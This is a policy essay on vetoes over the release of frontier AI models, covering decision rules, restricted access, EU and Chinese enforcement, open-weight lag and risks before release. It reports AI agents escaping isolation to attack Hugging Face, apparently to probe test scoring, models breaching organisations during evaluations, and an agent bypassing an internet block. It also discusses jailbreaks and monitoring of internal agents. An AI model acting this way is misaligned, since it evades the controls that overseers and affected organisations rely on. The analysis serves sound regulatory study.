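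But a ceiling doesn't supply the missing probabilities. Aircraft engineers can measure how often a pump or a sensor fails and calculate the chance that several fail together. Without a similar method for AI, a regulator with a 0.01 per cent ceiling must either refuse every model or accept estimates it can't check. The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, 50 casualties or $1 billion, specify the size of the harm but not its probability.

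The rules diverge sharply when the regulator knows only that the chance lies between 0.1 and 5 per cent.

| Rule | What the regulator needs | Decision on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | A single best estimate | Approve if it is below 1%, otherwise refuse |
| Break-even over a range | Upper and lower limits | None, because the range includes 1% |
| Maximin | A realistic worst case for each option | Refuse, unless refusal could be as disastrous |
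| Ceiling of 0.01% | Proof that the chance is lower | Refuse |

A legislature that creates a veto without choosing among these four rules leaves the choice to the agency. Only expected value and the break-even test account for a model's usefulness, so a law that requires the regulator to balance benefits and risks excludes strict versions of the other two.

### Approval for some uses and some users

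A regulator might avoid some of these problems by approving a model only for certain uses or certain people. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide, the drug that Frances Kelsey had kept off the market, to treat a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors could prescribe it and only registered pharmacies could supply it. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. The restrictions protected unborn children, who could not consent, while letting patients benefit from the drug.

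AI companies already divide access in a similar way. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and limited its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, to vetted defenders. When a member of the public asks Fable 5 about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It also planned to give selected biologists a version that would answer biology questions but still refuse to help with hacking. This resembles approving a drug for one disease and one group of patients.

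OpenAI had a comparable arrangement by June 2026, when Axios reported that only vetted security researchers and partners in government and business had unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models. OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full capabilities.

The break-even example shows why a regulator might favour safeguards with fuller access for vetted users. Suppose that giving everyone the unrestricted model brings $10 billion in benefits but carries a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, twice the benefit. If safeguards cut the chance to 0.2 per cent and remove 5 per cent of the benefit, release brings an expected net gain of $7.5 billion. Letting vetted defenders use the full model might also be worthwhile if it added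 $0.3 billion in benefits and 0.01 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of $0.1 billion.

The share of sessions that safeguards interrupt is a poor measure of the value they remove. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 made parts of its own protein design work about ten times faster, and it admits that Fable 5's safeguards also block harmless requests. A researcher working on pancreatic cancer may therefore lose far more from the safeguards than the average user. By the reasoning of Isakov and colleagues, a regulator should be most reluctant to refuse approval in such cases.

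Restricting access also makes the benefits easier to study. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* reports that organisations with early access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems since April, but it is unclear how many they would have found without it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that access was extended from about 50 partners to some 150 more. A regulator could require a developer to admit such a group in random order, then compare break-ins at the organisations admitted first with break-ins at those still waiting, which would serve as something like a control group.

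The comparison with thalidomide is weakest on enforcement. A pharmacist can refuse to hand over a pill, but a use restriction on a model depends on software recognising forbidden requests however they are disguised. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by its launch, but Anthropic reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. The company aims to make such attacks slow enough to detect, and it keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days for that purpose. A regulator could make this record-keeping a condition of approval.

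Limiting who can use a model also leaves room for misuse. A criminal can steal a vetted company's password, and an employee can misuse legitimate access. The developer currently chooses most of the users, so a small hospital with much to defend may wait longer for access than a large bank. A regulator could publish criteria and give access to anyone who met them, just as any patient who meets the conditions can receive a restricted drug.

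Neither kind of limit binds people who download an open-weight model. Both also do little about a model that exceeds its instructions, since it may do so even when its user is careful and honest. The regulator still has to decide whether to approve the model as a whole to address that danger.

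## How far a national veto reaches

A country that refuses a model usually can't stop the developer from offering it elsewhere. It can only keep the developer out of its own market, so its influence depends largely on how much that market is worth to the developer. The United States has more reach than most countries because many leading developers are American companies. Its export controls, for example, took Fable 5 offline worldwide.

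### The price of leaving

Suppose a developer makes a profit of $100 million a year, $30 million of it in the country with the veto. If supplying the evidence and making the changes the regulator wants costs $10 million a year, the developer complies, because it would keep $90 million by staying and $70 million by leaving. It leaves if the cost rises above $30 million. A developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in that country doesn't have this reason to comply, however low the cost.

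A developer could also stay and break the rules. Suppose the 100 in profit comes from 400 in revenue, and the law allows a fine of 3 per cent of revenue, or 12. Breaking the rules saves 10, so the fine deters the developer only if the chance of paying it is above 83 per cent. If the regulator can also take away the 30 in local profit, the developer risks losing 42, and a 24 per cent chance of being penalised is enough to deter it.

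### One version or two

A developer that stays in the market must then decide what to sell elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) studied this choice using the draft EU AI Act. The "Brussels effect" is the spread of European rules to other countries, either because companies follow them worldwide or because other governments copy them.

In the example, the developer earns 70 abroad. If it sells the approved version there, it loses 5 in sales because some customers dislike the extra refusals, and spends 2 running the additional safeguards, leaving 63. If maintaining a second version costs 10, selling that version abroad would leave 60, so the developer sells the approved version everywhere. If maintaining it costs 3, the developer is left with 67 and sells both versions.

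Siegmann and Anderljung expect a second version of a model to cost the most when compliance requires a fundamental change early in development. A rule that kept data about viruses out of pre-training would probably make a second version expensive, because the developer would have to train the model twice. A filter added to a finished model is much easier to switch off for foreign customers. Anthropic already sells the same underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, each with a different set of safeguards.

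The effect is also stronger where a few multinational companies serve a large market, customers keep buying when the price or quality changes, and a competent regulator enforces stricter rules than those elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the global AI market at 15 per cent or more, which would give it about half the leverage of the country in the example.

They thought companies would probably apply European rules to some general-purpose models worldwide, but that outright prohibitions would seldom spread, since a company can sell a banned product elsewhere. Refusing to approve a model in effect prohibits it, so the tests and safeguards a regulator demands may spread even when its refusals don't.

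Drug regulation offers some evidence that strict standards can spread. Carpenter and Ezell, summarising the history in Carpenter's *Reputation and Power*, write that European regulators long accepted cheaper experiments than the FDA did, took summaries instead of full data and set an easier standard for approval. Europe then moved towards the American standard, although competition for business might have pushed the United States to relax its rules instead. Many observers now consider European drug regulation the stricter of the two.

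Companies that wanted to sell drugs in the United States had to run the demanding trials anyway, which probably made it easier for Europe to ask for the same evidence. But a country with lax drug rules also has its own reason to tighten them, because its patients suffer when it approves a bad drug. A country that allows the release of a dangerous AI model may have less reason to tighten its rules, because much of the harm may fall on other countries.

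### Europe's power to close its market

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still don't need consent to release a model, so the Commission's power is more like the FRONTIER Act's emergency order than drug approval.

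The Commission first used these powers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Its AI Office sent some developers binding questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies received some of the August requests, and that an open licence doesn't excuse the developer of a high-risk general-purpose model from the Act's safety duties.

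By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

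Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in late November the Commission was still asking both companies for details. It had apparently not yet restricted or fined any frontier model. Uuk also summarises an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the Commission to be ready to go as far as removing models from the market. The signatories warn that the strictest duties currently depend on what developers declare about themselves.

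Fines may come too late to protect anyone. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. By then the model would be long out of date, so the power to restrict access matters more for safety.

In earlier disputes, mostly about privacy, OpenAI and Google gave regulators what they asked for rather than lose European customers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Google delayed its Bard chatbot in the EU that summer after the Irish regulator complained that it had not seen an assessment of the privacy risks.

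Meta responded differently in 2024. It released image-reading versions of its open-weight Llama model under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It was giving these models away, so excluding Europeans lost it few direct sales. But Meta also earns billions from advertising in Europe, and that revenue would count towards any fine based on its worldwide turnover. Such a fine may therefore be a serious threat even to a developer that earns nothing from its model.

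### China's filing system

China already requires something close to approval for chatbots. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose public generative AI service could shape opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice the company waits for clearance before it launches. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 302 services.

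A technical standard published in 2024 specified what companies should test. A service had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 or more questions. It also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The last two limits concern how often the model wrongly answers or refuses a question, rather than how often the regulator wrongly approves or refuses a model. Much of the standard concerns political content and discrimination, so passing it is little evidence that a model can't help someone carry out a cyberattack.

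China's approval system has great leverage over Chinese companies that depend on Chinese customers, but almost none over OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their services in China. Apple, which sells many phones in China, turned to Alibaba to provide AI features for those phones. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that only do research or use a model internally, so they are poorly suited to controlling what happens abroad once a Chinese company has published a model's weights.

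### Ways round a veto

Users can often reach a service that their country has blocked. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that after Italy banned ChatGPT, Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose.

Ordinary users are more likely than criminals to respect a ban. If, for example, a refusal stops 95 per cent of ordinary users but only 20 per cent of criminals, the country loses nearly all of the model's benefits and keeps 80 per cent of the misuse. A refusal works much better against accidents in everyday use, such as an agent deleting its owner's files, because these fall roughly in line with the number of users.

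Regulators can make evasion harder by acting against the companies that connect users to a product. When an EU ban on AI systems that create fake nude images took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). App stores and search engines matter much less for an open-weight model, since anyone with a copy can pass it on privately and no regulator can recall those copies.

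A developer might also move to a country where compliance is cheaper, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that such countries could attract laboratories and data centres. Moving doesn't help a developer escape a veto over sales, because it still needs consent to earn the 30 from customers in the vetoing country. Moving helps only if the rules also cover development. For example, a developer that spends 15 a year complying with rules on training would gain by moving if the move cost less than that.

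Developers can use computing power abroad more easily than they can move a laboratory there. Chinese developers had been able to use data centres in other countries to rent chips they could not legally buy. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to deal with this loophole. A country that regulated training at home would face the same problem if its developers rented computers abroad.

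### How far behind open models are

Even if a veto binds every domestic developer, a foreign developer may soon publish an equally capable model. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

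The gap may be longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but on a simulated attack against a company network it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

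These figures are rough. Interconnects AI points out that such comparisons usually run models in simple, standardised software, which may not match the tools developers train them to use. AISI says it probably slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to maximise their performance. It also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

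### Futile, or a head start?

On one reading, a veto is futile if the same capability will be freely available within months. Suppose a model would bring a country $3 billion in benefits but carries a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost that country $200 billion. The expected harm is $4 billion, so refusal is worthwhile if it removes the whole risk. If foreign models leave three-quarters of the risk in place, refusal prevents only $1 billion of expected harm and still costs $3 billion in benefits. Sacks also complains that China is only a short distance behind the United States, in which case refusal could lose the American lead.

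On another reading, a few months can be valuable. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar capabilities spread without the same safeguards. The value of that time depends on how quickly defenders work. If organisations repair 15 per cent of their remaining weaknesses each month, 52 per cent are left after four months and 32 per cent after seven.

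But a veto doesn't automatically lengthen this preparation time. Suppose a developer finishes a model in month 0, and a foreign rival normally releases an open equivalent four months after the model goes on sale. A regulator holds the model back for three months. The rival's model still arrives in month 4 if the rival works independently, but in month 7 if it copies models already on sale.

| Situation | Open equivalent appears | Preparation time if defenders get the model in month 0 | Preparation time if defenders wait until it goes on sale |
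|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | Month 4 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Three-month hold, rival works independently | Month 4 | 4 months | 1 month |
| Three-month hold, rival copies | Month 7 | 7 months | 4 months |

A hold that also shuts out defenders can therefore leave them with less time than they would have without a veto. Any hold still keeps the closed model itself from attackers for three months, which matters if its safeguards are weak. The case for using a veto to gain time is strongest when the regulator gives vetted defenders early access, as the American reviews of 2026 were meant to do. Those reviews don't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

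Defenders also have to get fixes to users, because a published fix can help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI reported in October that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

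Mythos Preview offers a natural test of how much rivals depend on copying. Anthropic limited access to it in April 2026, so foreign developers had little chance to train on its answers. If open models matched it after the usual four to seven months, that would suggest holding a model back does little to slow rivals. A much longer gap would suggest that it does delay them, although the gap could also be due to Mythos Preview being an unusually large advance.

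Records of real attacks would also help. A veto over closed models would prevent more harm if criminals mostly used those models, through stolen accounts or jailbreaks, than if they had already switched to open ones. Researchers could also measure how many known weaknesses hospitals, banks and power companies repaired during each period of early access. If they repaired very few, another three months would be worth little.

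### Recognising other countries' approvals

Separate vetoes could make a developer repeat the same tests for every country. Under existing agreements, governments usually share evidence but make their own final decisions. The United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections of drug factories but approve drugs separately. Britain has a faster route for medicines that certain foreign regulators have already approved, but its own regulator can still refuse them.

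Automatic recognition would be riskier. Suppose five countries each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If approval by any one of them counts everywhere, a developer that applies to all five has a 41 per cent chance of getting the model approved. Making any one country's refusal count everywhere would similarly raise the chance of wrongly refusing a good model. An agreement could avoid both problems by assigning each model to one lead regulator and requiring that regulator to share its evidence with the others.

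Members would need to agree on what counts as the same model after an update, which tests a model must pass, and how hard testers must try to bring out its abilities. They would also need to share raw results without leaking trade secrets or classified tests. Each country should keep the power to act alone in an emergency, as China did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States, whose regulator had certified the plane.

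A treaty would have to go further than mutual recognition, because if one country allowed a dangerous model's weights to be published, all the others would be exposed. It would need a common minimum standard for open-weight release and some way to detect large training runs. Carpenter and Ezell think harmonisation matters far more for AI than for drugs because the risks can spread so widely. They also worry that complete uniformity would stop countries from learning from each other's experiments, which is an argument for agreeing on the minimum and leaving the rest to each country.

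In November the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact, and the open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to support Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board for AI. The hardest part of either is bringing in a country that prefers to stay out. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that had not joined. An AI treaty could similarly close its members' markets to developers from countries outside it. That would put pressure on companies that sell their models, but a government could still pay its developers to give their models away.

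## Risks that arise before release

A release veto takes effect only when a developer wants to offer a model to outsiders. Drugs pose little risk before release because a new compound can't hurt patients until someone gives it to them, and drug law requires permission before the first human trial. A frontier model can do damage as soon as it is trained, and sometimes during training. Thieves can copy it, staff can use it inside the company, it can act on outside computers during a test, and it can help build a more capable successor.

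A model can pose risks before its release, and in this respect it is more like a dangerous germ than a drug. American laboratories must register with the government before keeping anthrax and other listed pathogens, and staff who handle them must pass a security check. These rules apply even if the laboratory never plans to sell anything.

### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model at once on rented computers and train it to stop refusing harmful requests, whereas someone who steals the formula of a new drug still has to manufacture it and find people to take it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in a little over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take more than nine days, and staff would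 have longer to notice it.

Model weights have already leaked from a restricted release. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and about a week later someone posted the weights online.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October and linked it to protecting weights from theft. It adds that nobody outside the company can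 check either the original date or the new one.

A release veto does not secure a model's weights. It may make them slightly more attractive to steal, because a foreign government that could otherwise have paid for access would have no legal way to use the model.

### Work inside the company

Developers often use their best models internally before anyone else can. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. An internal model may be able to read the company's code, start training runs and use passwords that no customer receives. If it exceeds its instructions, it could weaken the safeguards on later models or expose model weights.

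Developers therefore monitor their internal agents, and the monitoring needs testing too. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 exercise in which METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems to look for weaknesses.

### Three incidents in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*. METR investigated and concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring software worked. OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

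A release veto would not have applied, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and not offering them to anyone. Approval regulation might have required such a test, so a regulator that requires dangerous tests also needs rules for containing them. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own forecast, and others in the field may put the danger much lower or higher.

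On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. A veto would not have applied here either, because Anthropic could still have run the tests if a regulator had refused to let it sell any of the three models.

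The third incident happened during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got round a block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused most other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. A release veto would not have applied, because OpenAI had no finished model to submit for approval.

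A veto could still have had some indirect effect. A regulator that learned of these incidents could count them against the developer's next application, just as a drug company's record can affect how the FDA treats it. That would give developers a reason to contain their tests better, but also a reason to keep quiet about failures unless the law required disclosure.

### How much AI contributes to AI research

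Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to judge Claude's share. The figure also does not measure speed. If Claude led the easiest quarter of the tasks, Anthropic might not be developing models much faster.

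Over 11 weeks from August to October, METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to measure how fast the company was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they estimated progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help.

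Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks also favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on those may be faster than on messier work.

Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. A company also speeds up less than its fastest employees do if other steps still take as long as before. Suppose a project needs five weeks of programming and five weeks of waiting for training runs. Making the programming 12 times faster cuts the total from ten weeks to about five and a half, so the project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

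Some researchers distrust the whole subject. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train", according to Scientific American. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) answers part of that complaint, because METR takes no payment for such work. But outsiders can't check the study properly because, according to the study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

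Anthropic had already given the public a more reassuring account than it gave METR. In its published risk report in August, Anthropic said the acceleration had "not yet" reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the figures in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator that relied on published summaries could have missed this.

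### Could a veto make matters worse?

If a regulator refuses a model, the developer can keep using it for research. The public then loses the model's benefits while the developer still uses it to help build the next one. Outsiders have less chance to find the model's faults, and the gap grows between what the company can do and what everyone else knows about. The developer may also gain computing power for research. Suppose it uses 60 per cent of its computers to serve customers and 40 per cent for research. If the refusal lets it move 20 percentage points from customers to research, it can do 50 per cent more research.

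In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed almost the opposite of a release veto, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, but he argued that a company that did would start by restricting its own internal use. His rule wouldn't address the risk of someone using the leading model to attack a power grid, however, because it would give everyone else access to that model.

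Supporters of a veto reply that blocked revenue slows the developer. If a refused model would have earned $10 billion a year and the developer spends $15 billion a year on research, the lost revenue equals two-thirds of its research budget. But investors can replace that revenue. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. That would cover a loss of $10 billion a year for about eight years. A smaller developer couldn't raise that much, and even a large one would find it harder to raise money if investors expected the government to refuse its future models. The supporters' argument is therefore stronger for long or repeated refusals than for a delay of a month or two.

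Anthropic's experience offers some support to both sides. It held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Yet METR found that Anthropic's research sped up over the same year. Withholding a model evidently doesn't stop a developer from speeding up, though Anthropic was selling other models throughout and might have sped up more if it had released Mythos sooner.

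### Gates before release

A government could avoid the problem by also regulating earlier stages. Most proposals for doing so would control some activity, while others would only give the regulator information.

| Measure | What it controls | What the regulator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Release veto | Offering a model to outsiders | The finished model and its test results |
| Risk assessment before training | The start of a training run | Plans and forecasts |
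| Risk assessment before internal use | Staff use of a new model | The trained model and early test results |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Company records of what the model worked on |
| Permits under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Work on "advanced" AI | The developer's data centres and computer systems |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Everyday practice, training methods and incidents |
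| Reports by compute providers | Nothing directly | Who used how many chips, and for how long |

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could also stop development or internal use, but only after the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk.

#### Amodei's outline

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes five principles for legislation and rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Developers would assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers could not use a new model to help improve later ones until after a waiting period, possibly of 60 to 90 days. Finally, regulators could block the training or use of models above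 certain capability thresholds if their safeguards were too weak, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The proposal therefore combines a release veto with controls on training and internal use.

An assessment before training must rely on forecasts, because there is no model to test yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports requiring one but, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company could not easily game. An assessment before internal use gives the regulator much better evidence, but by then the developer has a model worth stealing.

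The effect of a waiting period depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose a team could build the new model's successor in 180 days with its current model, or in 120 days with the new one. During a 60-day wait, the team uses the current model and completes a third of the work. It then finishes the rest in 80 days with the new model, for a total of 140 days, which is 20 more than without the wait. If the new model could build its successor in 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the project to 80 days, a delay of 50. The rule therefore has little effect when each model helps modestly with the next, and much more when research is accelerating sharply, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent.

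Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In the first example, that would delay the team by less than five days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches critical capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Anthropic's rule also exempts research on alignment and security, and the company decides which research qualifies. A regulator enforcing a legal version would need records of what each model had worked on and someone able to tell a safety project from a capability project.

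Other critics think the whole outline is too weak. Common Dreams reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety organisation, said nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argued that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval would let companies continue with "a stamp of approval". That objection applies to every form of approval regulation, especially where evaluations are weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but doubted that the company would lobby for them. He said the only federal bill it had supported, an industry draft from October, included none of the sensible measures the essay describes.

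#### Permits for advanced AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until the federal government had comprehensive rules. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would then issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, a term its secretary could redefine as the technology changed (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Developers would have to open their data centres and computer systems to the department. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

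A permit of this kind would apply at every stage where the 2026 incidents occurred. It could also require good security before there were any weights to steal. But the regulator would have to decide with the least evidence, because the model often wouldn't exist yet. A wrongful refusal would also stop the research as well as the product.

The definition of superintelligence would need careful drafting. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. METR's findings and the attack on Hugging Face suggest that existing models already have the first two abilities to some degree. The ban could therefore cover products already on sale if either ability were enough, but it might apply only once the danger was well advanced if a system had to meet every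 criterion.

#### Evaluators in the building

Embedded evaluators can see things that no application form would reveal, such as whether staff skip a security check when a deadline is close. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that, under his September proposal, the evaluators would have a desk, a pass and a company laptop, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

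Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the idea, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's separate study of Anthropic ran into the same difficulty. A regulator could reduce it by reading the sensitive evidence in confidence, as the FDA does with drug companies' manufacturing secrets. Evaluators who saw a developer start an unsafe training run could also only report it, and someone else would need the legal power to halt it.

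#### Reports from compute providers

Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the company supplying it should notice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about a month on 100,000 chips that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report very large computing clusters. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report certain large training runs by foreign customers.

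Such reports can reveal a developer that has told the government nothing, but not what its model can do. They are less useful once training ends, because a model doing research can look much like a model answering customers. A developer could also split a training run among three providers, so the regulator would have to combine their reports to see the whole run. Some developers own their data centres and would be reporting on themselves. A regulator could still use the reports to decide which companies to inspect and where to place evaluators.
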